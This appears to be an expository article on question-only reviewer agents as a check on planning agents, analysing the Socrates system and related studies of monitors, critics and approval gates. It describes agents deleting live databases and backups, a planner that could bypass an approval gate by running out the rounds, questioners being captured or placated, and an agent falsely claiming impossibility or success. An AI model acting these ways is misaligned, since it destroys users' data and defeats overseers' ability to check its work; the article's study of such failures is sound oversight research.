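# Question-only agents as a check on planning agents

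## What a question-only check is and how it can fail

A question-only check is a way of reviewing a plan before anyone carries it out. One agent, the planner, writes the plan and can act on it. Another agent, the questioner, may only ask the planner questions about the plan. It cannot open or change the code, data, logs or documents behind the plan. These materials, and anything else the planner works on or produces, are called artifacts.

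Both agents are usually large language models, the systems behind chatbots. A model becomes an agent when a developer connects it to tools that let its output run commands and edit files. People can also fill either role, and human groups questioned plans long before models did. Some versions of the check add an approval gate, a rule that the planner may not proceed until another agent approves. *Socrates* (Vrabac, Hebbar and colleagues, 2026) describes a gated system built for machine-learning research.

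### Moving a database

Suppose a company wants to move its customer database to a new server, and the planner proposes four steps for Saturday night: take a fresh backup, copy the data across, point the website at the new copy, and delete the old server to stop paying for it. The questioner, which has read only this plan, asks where the backup will be once the old server is gone. The planner replies that the backup job writes to a volume called backup-01. The questioner asks which machine holds that volume. The planner checks the configuration and finds that backup-01 is a disk on the old server, so the last step would have destroyed the backup along with the original. The planner adds a step to copy the backup to separate storage and postpones the deletion for a week.

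The questioner did not know where the backup was. It only had to know that people sometimes keep backups in the wrong place, and the planner looked. This example shows the method at its best, but it also shows that the method depends on the planner, because every fact the questioner learned came through it.

The fault is realistic. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* describes an April 2026 incident in which a single call to a hosting service erased a company's live data and its backups, which were stored on the same volume. A month earlier, Fortune (2026) reported that the engineer Alexey Grigorev was updating a website with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, when the agent destroyed a database holding years of course data. According to the OECD's *AI Coding Assistant Accidentally Deletes 2.5 Years of Website Data* (2026), this happened during a server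 migration, and the backups were also deleted.

A questioner might not have prevented either loss. In the April incident, the agent ran a destructive command that nobody had requested, so there was no plan to ask about. In Grigorev's case, a setup mistake on a new laptop caused the automation to misidentify which system was real and which was safe to delete. If someone had asked the agent whether it was about to delete anything live, it would probably have said no unless the question prompted it to check.

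### Three meanings of "restricted"

People who call a reviewer restricted may mean that it is a weaker model than the planner, that it may only ask questions, or that it cannot see or change the work. A reviewer can have one of these restrictions without the others, and each has different drawbacks.

A reviewer's weakness is a poor guide to its performance. In *Groundability, Not Scale Alone*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) had six models from an earlier or smaller tier than GPT-5.4 review code changes written by a GPT-5.4 agent. Given a tidy but unchecked summary of the evidence, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model rejected 70% of the defective changes, while a Qwen model almost thirty times its size rejected 28%. When the researchers supplied the official test results, five of the six reviewers caught more defects and rejected fewer good changes, and two of them classified all 122 cases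 correctly. Developers do not ordinarily have those tests, so these results are an upper bound, but the comparison distinguishes poor reasoning from a lack of reliable evidence.

A rule that the reviewer may only ask questions is a role restriction, which limits what an agent may see, say or do, not how capable its model is. The questioner in *Socrates*, for example, runs on the same model as its planner. *MotivGraph-SoIQ* (2025), a system for generating research ideas, has a "mentor" agent that asks whether an idea is new, feasible and well reasoned, but neither gathers knowledge nor edits the idea. The line between asking and advising is not sharp, because advice can be phrased as a question, such as "Shouldn't the backup go to separate storage?"

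A checking agent's power to see work is also separate from its power to change it. *Opera* (Mei, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a critic, an agent that states what is wrong with a piece of work. The critic cannot run commands, open files or block the coding agent it watches, but it reads that agent's running record, including command output, and tells the agent what to fix. It is much freer than a questioner in what it can see and say.

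Not seeing the work seems the most serious of these limits. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) varied what a model acting as judge could see on seven public benchmarks, using three judges whose prices differed 10- to 17-fold. What the judge saw mattered more than which judge it was. On one benchmark, which asks whether claims agree with a source text, the best judge without the source scored 0.587, where 0.5 is chance, and the worst judge with the source scored 0.775. But those judges could not ask questions, whereas a questioner can recover some of what it cannot see by asking for it. How much it recovers depends on who is answering.

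### Improving a plan and judging a planner

A question-only check can help a cooperative planner find its own mistakes, as in the database example, or it can judge a planner whose training or instructions reward getting past the check. Developers often give both jobs to one agent, but there are reasons to doubt that an agent good at either job will be good at the other.

An agent's skill at ranking answers doesn't show whether its criticism will improve them. *Evaluating Judges as Evaluators* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models trained to judge answers in mathematics, coding and instruction following. One 70-billion-parameter judge was better at picking the best of ten answers than the strongest conventional scoring model in the comparison. But when the model that wrote the answers revised them using that judge's criticism, the results were only about 95% as good as those from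 methods that needed less computation. All six judges that could take part in the revision test fell short of those methods. These were small models by the standards of late 2026, and criticism can help. The critic in *Opera* raised the share of tasks that coding agents completed by up to 15 percentage points.

A more worrying problem is that a questioner that improves plans may still fail as a check. Its questions help a willing planner find problems, but the planner must still look for them, report them truthfully and make the repair. An unwilling planner may answer the same question with only a plausible sentence. Guo and colleagues call an agent's own account of its work testimony, and distinguish it from evidence that someone has checked. In their experiments, the agents' own reports revealed 19 of 24 omissions that the researchers had planted, which is a useful rate but depends on the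 agent being honest.

Designers sometimes withhold an agent's own explanations from the model that judges its actions. Anthropic describes an approval gate for Claude Code in which a second model, instead of a human, checks each action before it runs. This model sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but Anthropic removes everything the agent writes in its own voice so that the agent cannot persuade the model to approve an action. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* announces that such a gate now runs by default on several subscription plans. A questioner, by contrast, sees only the plan and what the planner says.

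A system can also give the two jobs to different parties. *Socratic agents for autonomous scientific discovery in high-dimensional physical systems* (2026) describes a laboratory system in which one agent questions the reasoning of the agent that plans the experiments, and a separate supervisor can veto unsafe actions.

Judging also needs its own measures, because a judge that rejects everything misses no faults. Guo and colleagues report both how many bad changes and how many good changes a reviewer rejects. On one set of cases, GPT-4.1, working from unchecked evidence, rejected 91% of the bad changes but also 86% of the good ones.

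### Why restrict a reviewer at all

Not seeing the work is a serious disadvantage for a restricted reviewer, but there are three reasons to use one. It cannot do damage, it cannot pass its own errors to the planner as instructions, and it is cheap.

A questioner with no tools cannot do direct damage, such as deleting a server. It can still do harm, because its questions may lead the planner to change something that was right. When Kumar and colleagues told a model to revise its finished arithmetic solutions, without giving it any criticism, it made 69 of 265 correct solutions wrong.

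The reason about instructions is stronger. Vrabac and colleagues argue that when a managing agent gives orders, the worker inherits the manager's blind spots. A questioner that wrongly believes a backup belongs on the same machine as the data cannot order the planner to put it there. Kumar and colleagues provide some indirect support. They had a model revise its answers using reports from a judge that could not see the user's instructions. The revisions fixed 90 requirements that the original answers had missed but broke 331 that they had met. In 185 of the 331 cases, the judge had wrongly reported the requirement as unmet. A reviewer that may only ask questions cannot make that false report, though it can hint at it. The other 146 were side effects of edits aimed at something else, and questions can prompt such edits too.

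A questioner produces only text and needs no tools or computing resources of its own. But each question worth asking may lead to an investigation that takes up the planner's time.

### Capture and placation

When the planner wants approval, the check can fail in two ways that are easy to confuse.

Capture means that the questioner starts helping the planner get approval instead of testing the plan. Political scientists use the word for regulators who end up serving the industry they regulate. Suppose the company in the example makes many such moves, and the planner opens every discussion by remarking that the maintenance window is short and that earlier questions turned up nothing. By the tenth move, the questioner is asking, "Could you mention a restore test, so that I can approve this?" The questioner has kept to its role restriction by only asking a question, but that question tells the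 planner how to pass.

Placation means that the planner ends the questioning with answers or token changes that leave the fault in place. Suppose the questioner asks where the backup will be. The planner replies that the backup job has reported success every night for three months, and it adds "Confirm backup before proceeding" to the plan. The reply may well be true and the new line sounds prudent, but the backup is still on the old server. The questioner is still trying to test the plan, but it approves because it cannot check for itself where the backup is.

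*Adversarial Review* (2026), which pairs a reviewing agent with a critic, describes something close to capture in code review. In one case study, the reviewer approved a change and the critic raised a concern, then gave way, even though the researchers confirmed the concern by hand. In this single case, the critic may just have lost an argument it should have won. But a critic that yields whenever the reviewer holds firm no longer acts as a check.

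A planner can placate its questioner without meaning to deceive it. Mei and colleagues record separately whether an agent acted on a piece of advice and whether the original problem went away, because one often happens without the other. In one of their examples, the agent adds the safeguard the critic suggested and the required test still fails. The smallest model they tested edited its work after criticism as often as a larger one, but it resolved only about half of its problems of two common kinds. The larger model seldom edited immediately, but eventually resolved most of its problems. A questioner that counts a quick change to the plan as success will therefore reward the planner that resolves fewer problems.

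### When questioning does more good than harm

Even with a willing planner, questioning can lower the average quality of plans, because it can spoil good ones. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) ran agents on the same tasks with and without a critic that stepped in when it predicted failure. Their formula for the change in success rate is p·r − (1 − p)·d, where p is the share of tasks the agent fails on its own, r is the share of those failures that the critic turns into successes, and d is the share of successes that it turns into failures.

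A question-only check needs one more factor, because a questioner that cannot see the artifacts may never ask about the fault. Let p be the chance that a plan has a serious fault, a the chance that some question bears on that fault, r the chance that the planner then repairs it, and d the chance that questioning makes a sound plan worse. Then:

change in the chance of a sound plan = p·a·r − (1 − p)·d

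This version and the numbers below are illustrative, not published results. If p = 0.4, a = 0.5, r = 0.6 and d = 0.05, then 40 out of 100 plans have a serious fault. Questions bear on the fault in 20 of them, and the planner repairs 12. Questioning also spoils 3 of the 60 sound plans, so 69 plans end up sound, a change of +0.09. If d rises to 0.25 and the other values stay the same, the planner still repairs 12 faulty plans but questioning spoils 15 sound ones. The change is then −0.03, and the company would have had more sound plans without questioning.

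Questioning is also less likely to help when the original plans are good. It helps only when p is greater than d/(a·r + d), which is about 0.14 with the lower value of d and 0.45 with the higher one.

A d of 0.25 is plausible, since 69 of the 265 arithmetic solutions were spoiled, a rate of 0.26. *From Uncertainty to Action* (Li, Duan and colleagues, 2026) interrupted agents at random points in runs that would otherwise have succeeded, using four kinds of help that ranged from a prompt to reflect to a stronger model's next move. All four lowered the success rate, by as much as 0.14 for one agent and 0.32 for another. Vasudev and colleagues' critic predicted failure very well, but when it intervened, one of their agents still dropped from 64% to below 40% on a question-answering test. The same critic helped slightly on household tasks that agents nearly always failed. None of these interventions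 was a series of questions about a plan. Questions may well do less harm, but the fact that the questioner changes nothing itself doesn't establish that, so it has to be measured.

In the formula, capture lowers a, because a captured questioner stops asking about the fault. A placating planner lowers r while the plan appears to improve.

Experiments that score finished work, such as those on *Socrates*, measure the total change without separating its parts. Experiments in which a model gives up a correct answer under questioning measure d. Those with devil's advocates, people assigned to argue against a proposal, bear mostly on a and r. In consultancy, a judge questions an expert who may be defending a wrong answer, and researchers count how often the judge decides correctly. This measures the judge's performance, which the formula doesn't include.

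## A question-only advisor for a machine-learning agent

In *Socrates*, the planner is an agent that enters machine-learning competitions, and the questioner reviews each experiment before the planner runs it. A language model can usually explain the standard mistakes of machine learning when asked, yet agents running on the same model still make them. Vrabac and colleagues conclude that the model has the knowledge, but that it is missing from the text the agent is working from when it chooses its next step. They built the system around the claim that questions can bring the knowledge into that text, a process they call knowledge activation.

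Agents with the questioner scored better than agents without it. But a second agent that only offered encouragement produced most of the same gain, so there is little evidence that the questions themselves helped.

### How the system works

The planner, called the Scientist, can run commands, write Python code, and read and write files. Before each experiment, it writes a report giving its hypothesis, its method and the result it expects. The questioner reads the report and replies with questions, and the discussion continues until the questioner outputs the marker APPROVED. The planner may not run the experiment before then. The discussion also has a maximum number of rounds, but the project page doesn't explain what happens if they run out without approval. If the experiment then goes ahead, the planner can bypass the questioner by prolonging the discussion until it reaches the limit.

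The questioner may not state facts, propose solutions or give the planner instructions, and it has no tools. The slides for *Socrates* give "try a different architecture" as an example of a forbidden instruction. Developers can enforce the rule about tools by not connecting any. The other rules depend on what the questioner writes, and models sometimes break rules like these. Ashok Kumar and Lan (2024) note in *Improving Socratic Question Generation using Data Augmentation and Preference Optimization* that models prompted to guide students with questions sometimes give away the solution. *Mitigating Scaffolding Collapse in Socratic Tutors via Representation Alignment* (2026) checks tutoring models for five kinds of lapse, including revealing the answer and failing to ask a question.

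The planner keeps its tools during the discussion, so it can answer a question by running an analysis, much as the planner in the database example checked the configuration. Without the tools, it could answer many of the questions only with an opinion.

At the end of each session, the system discards the planner's conversation. A new instance then starts from what is on disk: the experiment folders, the logs and a file with the best score so far. This is meant to stop the planner from endlessly refining an approach that has stalled. The questioner keeps the full discussion from every session, so only it has a record of why earlier planners dropped an idea. But any drift towards capture in the questioner would also carry over from one session to the next.

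### Two exchanges

One of the five tasks is to build a model that predicts how RNA molecules degrade, which matters for COVID vaccines. After its first experiment, the planner reported an 80.5% gap between its results on the training data and on the validation data, which it had held back to check the model. It proposed switching to XGBoost, a popular method that combines many decision trees. The questioner asked whether the gap was "overfitting, distribution shift, or something else". Overfitting means that the model has learned quirks of its training examples, and distribution shift means that the two sets of data differ systematically.

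The planner had proposed a remedy without looking for the cause of the problem, and the question prompted it to look for one. It measured how much each of its 963 input features contributed to the predictions and found that 512 contributed nothing. The gap fell to 27.6%, and the planner eventually cut its features to about 250. Further questions revealed information leaking into feature selection, and a change of scale that made the eighth experiment impossible to compare with the earlier ones. When the planner worked alone, it got its best validation score in its first experiment, then ran ten more on variants of one method.

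The discovery about the features probably explains less of the improvement than it seems to. In a model made of decision trees, a feature with zero importance is normally one the trees never use, so deleting it changes little. The planner also removed about 200 features that did contribute something and rescaled its data, and either change could have mattered more.

In the second exchange, the task was to detect contact between American football players from tracking data and video. The model produces a probability of contact, and a threshold turns it into a yes or a no. The questioner asked, "who chose the threshold 0.3, and how?" The answer exposed the common error of choosing the threshold that scores best on the validation data. Validation data should show how a model will do on cases it has not seen, and a score picked for being high no longer shows that. The planner working alone made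 this error and scored 0.557 in validation but only 0.198 on the final test, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. With the questioner, the planner scored 0.639 in validation and 0.584 on the final test.

This is a very good question because it asks where a number in the planner's own report came from and suggests no alternative. But according to the project page, the questioner also "enforced" a threshold chosen from training data alone. An agent that may only ask questions can enforce something only by withholding approval, so part of the credit belongs to the approval gate.

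The threshold is also unlikely to explain the whole difference. With the questioner, the planner changed its type of model, went from 10 features to 18 and combined models trained from several random starting points. A single number tuned on validation data seldom causes a drop as large as 0.557 to 0.198. According to the paper, encouragement was not enough to expose the threshold error, yet the encouraged planner scored 0.537 on the test. If it made the same error, the error had little effect on its score.

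### What the scores show

The tasks come from MLE-bench (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024), a set of 75 data-science competitions hosted on the website Kaggle. MLE-bench splits each competition's public training data into a new training set and a private test set (*Assembling Insights for Agentic Machine Learning Engineering Systems*, 2026). The "Kaggle test scores" in *Socrates* are therefore scores on these private test sets.

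Vrabac and colleagues ran five tasks under three conditions. In the first, the planner worked alone. In the second, it had a companion that produced only generic encouragement, such as "please continue to iterate and improve". The companion took as many turns and wrote as much text as the questioner, so that the comparison would separate the effect of what the second agent says from the effect of having one. The third was the full system. All the agents ran on Claude Haiku, one of Anthropic's small models, and each run had six hours, enough for 5 to 16 experiments.

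| Task | Planner alone | With encouragement | With questions | Gain over planner alone | Gain over encouragement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statoil (icebergs in radar images) | 0.255 | 0.251 | 0.229 | 10.5% | 8.9% |
| COVID (RNA degradation) | 0.389 | 0.308 | 0.294 | 24.4% | 4.7% |
| Ventilator (air pressure) | 1.534 | 0.815 | 0.853 | 44.4% | −4.5% |
| NFL (player contact) | 0.198 | 0.537 | 0.584 | 195.4% | 8.8% |
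| Smartphone (GPS position) | 6.285 | 5.993 | 5.984 | 4.8% | 0.2% |

Lower scores are better on every task except NFL.

The main reported result is a mean improvement of 55.9% over the planner alone. Most of that comes from the NFL task, and without it the mean is 21%. NFL is the only task on which a gain can exceed 100%, because gains on the other tasks are reductions in error, and error can't fall below zero. If the NFL gain is instead measured as a reduction in the distance from a perfect score, it is 48%, and the mean for all five tasks falls to about 26%.

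By the authors' calculation, encouragement alone improved on the planner alone by a mean of 49%. The questioner improved on encouragement by a mean of 3.6%. The authors write that this second margin is the one that measures the nature of the questioning, so by their own standard it is the effect of the questions. On one task, Ventilator, the questioner did worse than encouragement. The authors plausibly attribute this loss to review taking time away from trying more models.

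"Please continue" may not have helped as much as it appears to have. The planner alone had two disastrous runs. In one of them, on Ventilator, it built an input feature from the column it was supposed to predict, which was available in training but missing in the test. Its validation error was 0.008 and its test error was 1.534. The encouraged planner got the best test score of the three on this task, although nobody asked it about leaks. A second run of the planner alone might also have avoided the mistake.

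Most of these comparisons are between single runs, and results vary from run to run. To measure that variation, the authors ran the planner alone ten times on the Smartphone task. The mean score was 4.07 and the standard deviation, a measure of how far runs typically fall from the mean, was 0.63. They then wrongly report that the questioned planner's 3.47 is below 3.44, the score one standard deviation better than the mean, and the slides repeat the mistake. If the scores follow a bell curve, about one in six runs of the planner alone would do as well as 3.47. These figures also don't match the Smartphone scores in the table, which are all near 6. The figures may be validation scores, but the project page doesn't label them that way.

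Smartphone's standard deviation of 0.63 is 15.5% of its mean, while no gain over encouragement in the table is larger than 8.9%. If the other tasks vary as much as Smartphone does, any of those gains could be luck. The questioner beat encouragement on four of the five tasks, but if the two were equally good, it would still win on at least four in 19% of such experiments. Both kinds of second agent beat the planner alone on all five tasks (the text understates this as four), which would happen by luck only 3% of the time for either one. This is decent evidence that some second agent helps, though both results depend on the same five runs of the planner alone.

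The difference between validation and test scores is a better argument for the questions. On Statoil, the planner alone had the best validation score of the three, 0.167, and the worst test score. The questioned planner had the worst validation score, 0.236, but the best test score, 0.229, so its validation score was a close estimate of its test performance. The NFL scores show the same pattern. We should expect this if the questions made the planner more careful about its methods, and it is harder to explain by persistence alone. The result still needs to be replicated.

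Even a reliable gain over encouragement would not show that the questions caused it. According to the project page, the full system also includes the questioner's lasting memory and an approval gate. A fair test would give the encouraging agent the same memory and power to withhold approval. It would also restart the planner equally often in every condition, since a fresh start alone might stop it from fixating on one method.

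The experiment also lacked a condition with generic questions. *CuriousTogether* (2026) included one in its tests of groups of three agents. In that condition, each agent asked one short question that checked the group's reasoning. This worked about as well on tightly defined reasoning problems as questions from agents prompted to be curious, but the curious agents did better on tasks that called for exploration. The faults in the COVID and NFL exchanges are textbook ones, and a fixed list that included "How did you choose the threshold?" might have caught them without a questioner.

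*Socrates* appears to have no independent replication or published correction. The project page gives the venue as COLM 2026, a conference on language modelling, but ICML also lists the same abstract, without naming a track or workshop. Both may be right, since researchers often present work at a workshop and publish it elsewhere.

### Questions that contain advice

Vrabac and colleagues argue that because the questioner cannot transfer information, any improvement must come from the planner's own knowledge. But in one of their own examples, the questioner does transfer information. It tells a newly started planner that "a previous attempt at pretrained models on this data showed poor domain transfer" and asks what makes its approach different. The first half is an experimental result that the new planner does not remember and the model could not have learned in training. The planner might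 have found it in the logs, but the questioner saved it the search and supplied an interpretation. Vrabac and colleagues acknowledge that the question includes a past fact, but reply that it leaves the analysis to the planner. That is true, but the question still gives the planner information.

A question can also give advice without stating any facts. From "How many features have zero importance?", another example from the project page, the planner learns which analysis to run. A planner asked only why its validation results were poor would have had to think of that analysis itself. Some questions are mostly criticism. *A non-coding coding agent* describes a hobby project in which the agent may read code but only ask questions about it, and one of its questions is "Why did you put all 1000 lines in one file?"

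*Socratic agents for autonomous scientific discovery in high-dimensional physical systems* gives a clearer example, from an optics laboratory. The planner had assumed that a sharper focus and a denser scan would always give a better measurement. The questioner asked whether this took account of how efficiently the instrument collects light, how the object scatters it, how the detector responds and whether neighbouring measurements repeat each other. The planner then produced a better explanation, in which the quality of a measurement depends on illumination and the four factors already named in the question.

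Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Re-Search*, help to show when a question carries no information. They had models play a version of Twenty Questions, in which the model sees the problem that a published paper addresses and must work out the paper's solution by asking another model that has read it. If P is the problem, S the hidden solution, H the record of T questions and answers, and A the set of permitted answers, then

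I(S; H | P) ≤ T·log₂|A|

The left side is the amount of information about the solution that the record contains, beyond what the problem already reveals. With 100 questions and three permitted answers (yes, no and unknown), it can be at most about 158 bits. The proof assumes that each new question is independent of the solution, given the problem and the record so far. The model asking the questions doesn't know the solution, so only the answers can add information about it.

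In *Socrates*, the concern is what the planner learns from the questions, and the equivalent assumption fails. The questioner remembers results that the planner has lost and can write any question, so a question can carry as much information as any other sentence of the same length. A designer could limit this information by making the questioner choose from a fixed list. A choice from a list of 101 questions conveys at most log₂ 101, or about 6.7 bits.

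Oliaro, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Ask, Don't Equip*, wrote a list of that length for KernelSeek, a coding agent that speeds up programs for graphics chips. A question qualifies only if it contains no answer and the agent can settle it by measuring something with ordinary tools. Specific knowledge gets into such questions easily. In their first attempt, 21 of the 48 questions they drew from their own sessions with the agent named the rival program it was trying to beat.

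A designer who just wants better plans will welcome a hint hidden in a question if it is right. If it is wrong, it can mislead the planner almost as much as an instruction would, so the protection against a questioner's blind spots is weaker than the authors suggest. Hidden hints do less damage to their claim about knowledge activation. The planner and questioner run on the same model, so a hint about feature importance still shows that the model had the relevant knowledge. It doesn't show that the planner retrieved that knowledge, because the questioner may have retrieved it and passed it on, as a critic that simply stated the problem would.

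### Whether the planner already had the knowledge

*Socrates* bases its case for unused knowledge mainly on a contrast between two scores. Leading models answer more than 88% of the machine-learning questions correctly on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, but agents win at least a bronze medal in only 16.9% of MLE-bench competitions. Chan and colleagues reported the second figure in October 2024 for OpenAI's o1-preview. The *Socrates* page calls it the state of the art, but it no longer was in 2026. The contrast is also weak evidence, because someone who can pick the right definition of overfitting out of four may still be a poor engineer, and a medal depends on beating other competitors.

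The exchanges are more persuasive. On the Statoil task, the questioner asked whether the planner's strategy was aimed at closing the gap in its results. The planner said it had been avoiding deep learning since an earlier graphics processor error, and it then developed new features suited to radar images. The question, as reported on the project page, did not mention graphics processors or features.

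*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides independent evidence, from a much simpler setting, that models fail to use what they know. The researchers had a model find its way through a small grid with walls, a key and a locked door. They estimated from the model's internal activity where it "believed" it was, inferred from its choices which positions it preferred, and calculated how much worse its actual move was than the best move given those beliefs and preferences. This gap averaged 0.467 when the model had to move immediately and 0.268 after it had reasoned, even though the estimates of its position became less precise. In three failures the researchers examined, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and moved into the wall anyway.

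So at least one model has this gap, and more reasoning narrowed it. The researchers asked for those reports separately and did not feed them back before the move, so the study doesn't show whether a well-timed question would have prevented the collision.

KernelSeek comes closer to testing that. A person sent the agent short messages while it worked on a program for computing attention, a central operation in language models. The goal was to match the speed of FlashAttention-3, a highly optimised program for the same job. While the agent was tuning one part of its program, the person asked which configurations were dragging down the average. The agent made a table, which it could have done at any time, and found three groups of cases running at about a hundredth of the target speed because they still used slow fallback code. Fixing that raised the program's average speed from 0.44 to 0.96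 of the target in four hours. Oliaro and colleagues report that every large gain they traced followed a question that moved the agent's attention elsewhere or challenged a limit it had claimed, and that none followed a message supplying missing information.

They also built a rival agent with retrieved documentation, processed performance data and a store of past lessons, but no human guidance. It stalled at about half the speed of FlashAttention-3, while KernelSeek reached 1.13 times that speed. The difference is large, but each agent was run only once, and KernelSeek had spent the previous two days on a closely related task. It also had a human expert deciding what to ask. Only 27% of the 162 messages across the whole project were primarily questions, and 36% were instructions. KernelSeek is good evidence that an outsider can redirect an agent with very few words, but weaker evidence for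 a rule that allows only questions.

### Asking compared with telling

Unlike *Socrates* and KernelSeek, the optics project compared a questioner with an otherwise similar reviewer that could state its objections. Its researchers ran the planner alone, with a generic reviewer, with a critic that could make direct corrections, and with the same critic limited to questions. The question-only version did best on physical consistency, valid plans, efficiency and final performance. The unrestricted critic identified weaknesses more directly, but it often replaced the planner's reasoning with its own corrections.

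This is the most direct support for the restriction, but it has two weaknesses. A human scientist supervised the questioning and may be responsible for some of its quality. Some of the project's scores are also easy to raise with this kind of questioning. Over seven rounds, the planner's explanations improved on a measure of completeness, which is higher when an explanation connects illumination, propagation, the object, collection and detection. A questioner that asks about each of these in turn will raise that score even if the planner understands the experiment no better. This objection applies less to the results for valid plans and final performance.

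The questioner in *Socrates* tends to move a planner off its current approach, but a ban on proposing ideas can also serve nearly the opposite purpose. *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026) describes supervisor agents that review research proposals and may not suggest directions of their own. Their job is to keep each researcher committed to its proposal for at least 60 steps.

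### Weaker questioners, stronger planners and planners that want approval

Vrabac and colleagues did not test a questioner weaker than its planner. Results from Gao and colleagues suggest that such a questioner would struggle to think of good questions but could recognise them. When four models each proposed a question and one of them chose which to ask, the final scores were nearly the same whichever model chose, and the weaker models scored more than a point higher on a ten-point scale than when they played alone. A weak questioner might therefore do well if it could choose from a list of good questions.

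Stronger models may miss the important question too. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) gave models 43 planning tasks in which an operator held facts the models needed, along with similar-looking facts that made no difference to the plan. The models uncovered the needed facts only 5 to 11 percentage points more often than the irrelevant ones. This suggests that a in the earlier formula, the chance that some question bears on the fault, is low. A questioner in *Socrates* has an easier job in one respect, because its question can succeed by making the planner look, even if the questioner learns nothing from the answer.

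The effect of a stronger planner is also unknown. The authors expect the benefit to shrink but not disappear. KernelSeek gives some reason to agree, although its questioner was a person. It ran at least partly on Claude Opus models, which are much more capable than Haiku, and still needed someone to ask about the slow cases. Oliaro and colleagues have designed but not yet run an experiment comparing a human questioner, an automatic one using their list, and no questioner.

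The largest gap concerns a planner that wants approval for its own sake. *Socrates* lists a misleading questioner among its open questions, but not a misleading planner. Its planner had little reason to mislead, because a bad experiment would only hurt its score, although each round of questions used up some of its six hours. KernelSeek gives an example of what can happen when an agent wants to finish. The agent's messages claimed 126 times that it had reached a limit or that something was impossible. In one session, a model acting as judge accepted the agent's claim to have met the goal, and a person who could see the measurements overturned the decision by pointing out that the program was still well below the target speed. The questioner in *Socrates* has only the planner's word. If the football planner had answered that 0.3 was a standard threshold, the questioner could not have opened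 the code to check.

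## Reviewers that can look at the work and reviewers that can only ask

Opening the code would have settled the question about the football threshold. To measure what a reviewer loses when it can't do that, a researcher could have one reviewer check the same plans three times: with the artifacts, without them, and without them but able to question the planner. Nobody seems to have run this experiment, but some studies vary what a reviewer can see, and others hide facts that an agent can get only by asking.

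### What access is worth

Li and colleagues tested four kinds of help for working agents, including a critic that can look things up and an advisor that cannot. The critic works in a copy of the agent's live environment, where its instructions allow it to read anything but change nothing. It checks the agent's work against the environment's actual state and, if it finds a problem, sends a critique and a corrected next step. The advisor reads only the agent's log and a set of notes on mistakes from other tasks.

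The researchers tested both reviewers on three benchmarks, in which agents write code to operate simulated apps, do household tasks in a text game, or shop in a simulated store. A monitor decided when each reviewer should step in, either during a run or after rewinding a finished one. With Gemma 4 31B, an open-weight Google model, as the agent, the critic raised scores by an average of 3.3 percentage points across the six combinations of benchmark and timing. The advisor raised them by an average of 6.5 points and did better than the critic in all six.

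Looking at the work may still be useful. The log included the output of the agent's own commands, so the advisor could see much of what the critic could look up, and it had notes on what to look for. Critics also don't always use their access. When the agent was a Qwen model, its critic averaged 1.06 model calls per review, which suggests that it usually gave a verdict without opening anything. A questioner that sees only the plan has less information than either reviewer, but a developer could easily give it notes on past failures.

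A reviewer also does better when it knows exactly what the task requires. In *Beyond Corrected Actions*, Zeng, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had Gemma 4 31B review runs by three smaller agents on airline and retail customer-service tasks. The reviewer explained each mistake and wrote a better action, and the agents were then trained on these corrections. Before training, the agents completed an average of 38% of tasks. Training raised this to 46% when the reviewer had seen neither the reference solution nor the grading criteria, and to 53% when it had seen both. Detailed instructions on what counts as a mistake mattered less, since a reviewer with the reference material and only minimal instructions still got the agents to 50%.

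So the reviewer without privileged information provided about half the benefit. But an answer key reveals more than a plan's files would, and these critiques improved the agents' later work rather than the work under review.

Training can improve a reviewer without giving it anything more to look at. In *Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes*, Polezhaev, Liskavets and colleagues (2026) trained Caddie, a 4-billion-parameter critic that reads the agent's record and writes advice. Training rewarded advice when the agent went on to complete its task. On questions that require combining facts from several passages, an agent running on the same small model succeeded 22% of the time alone and 23% with an untrained copy of that model as its critic. It succeeded 29% of the time with advice from the much larger Kimi K3 and 47% with advice from Caddie. On household tasks, the four figures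 were 24%, 20%, 30% and 50%. The skill did not always transfer, and with one version of Caddie, a stronger agent doing web research dropped from 49% to 45%.

Caddie tells the agent what to do, so its results don't show that questions would work as well. But the same method could train a questioner, by rewarding questions after which the planner does better.

Reviewers with full access to the work still miss many faults. In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) planted five changes in each of a set of software projects, so that the code no longer did what its documentation described. In one example, a scoring program that was supposed to require exact matches also accepted answers with a similar meaning. The projects' own tests still passed after every change. Eight models then reviewed the documentation and the code, and were scored on three measures of how well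 they identified the changes and located the evidence. No model working directly from the files scored above 0.69 on any measure, where 1 is perfect. A tool that sorted the evidence by behaviour and set it beside the relevant documentation raised all eight models' scores on one of the measures, for example from 0.46 to 0.67 for GPT-5.6 Sol. A reviewer with access still has to decide where to look, much as a question-only reviewer has to decide what to ask.

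### Models that criticise their own work

If a questioner without access to the work runs on the same model as the planner, as in *Socrates*, the check resembles a model criticising its own work. Studies from 2023 and 2024 found that models gained little from self-criticism, or did worse, unless they had an outside checker. Li and colleagues cite one such study, *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*.

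Later results are mixed. When Polezhaev and colleagues let Kimi K3 ask another copy of itself for advice, its success rate fell from 39% to 30% when it was given the relevant passages, and from 20% to 19% when it had to search Wikipedia. The 4-billion-parameter model gained about 2 and 6 points from its own advice on the same two tests but lost almost 4 points on household tasks. Li and colleagues improved Gemma's results by 0.2 to 8 points by having it reflect on its own progress at moments chosen by a monitor, which they had trained on the measured effects of earlier interruptions. In Zeng and colleagues' experiment, Gemma learned from critiques of its own runs and improved from 65% to 69% in customer service and from 53% to 61% in online shopping, but it had the reference solutions when it wrote the critiques.

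The more reliable gains all came from methods that used information from outside the model. A question-only check can also use such information if the planner looks for it before answering, but otherwise the check is only self-criticism split between two agents.

### Facts that an agent can get only by asking

*From Questions to Decisions* reverses the roles of a question-only check, because the planner asks the questions. It is still a good test of whether a model can find a missing fact by asking.

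In one task, the planner schedules door-to-door rides with two vehicles and tries to keep the total distance short. It has a solver and the company's records, which show that vehicle 1 must be back by 11:40. The operator, played by a person or a model, has notes on what the records leave out, including that vehicle 1 must be back by 10:00 today. The planner learns this if it asks when vehicle 1 has to return.

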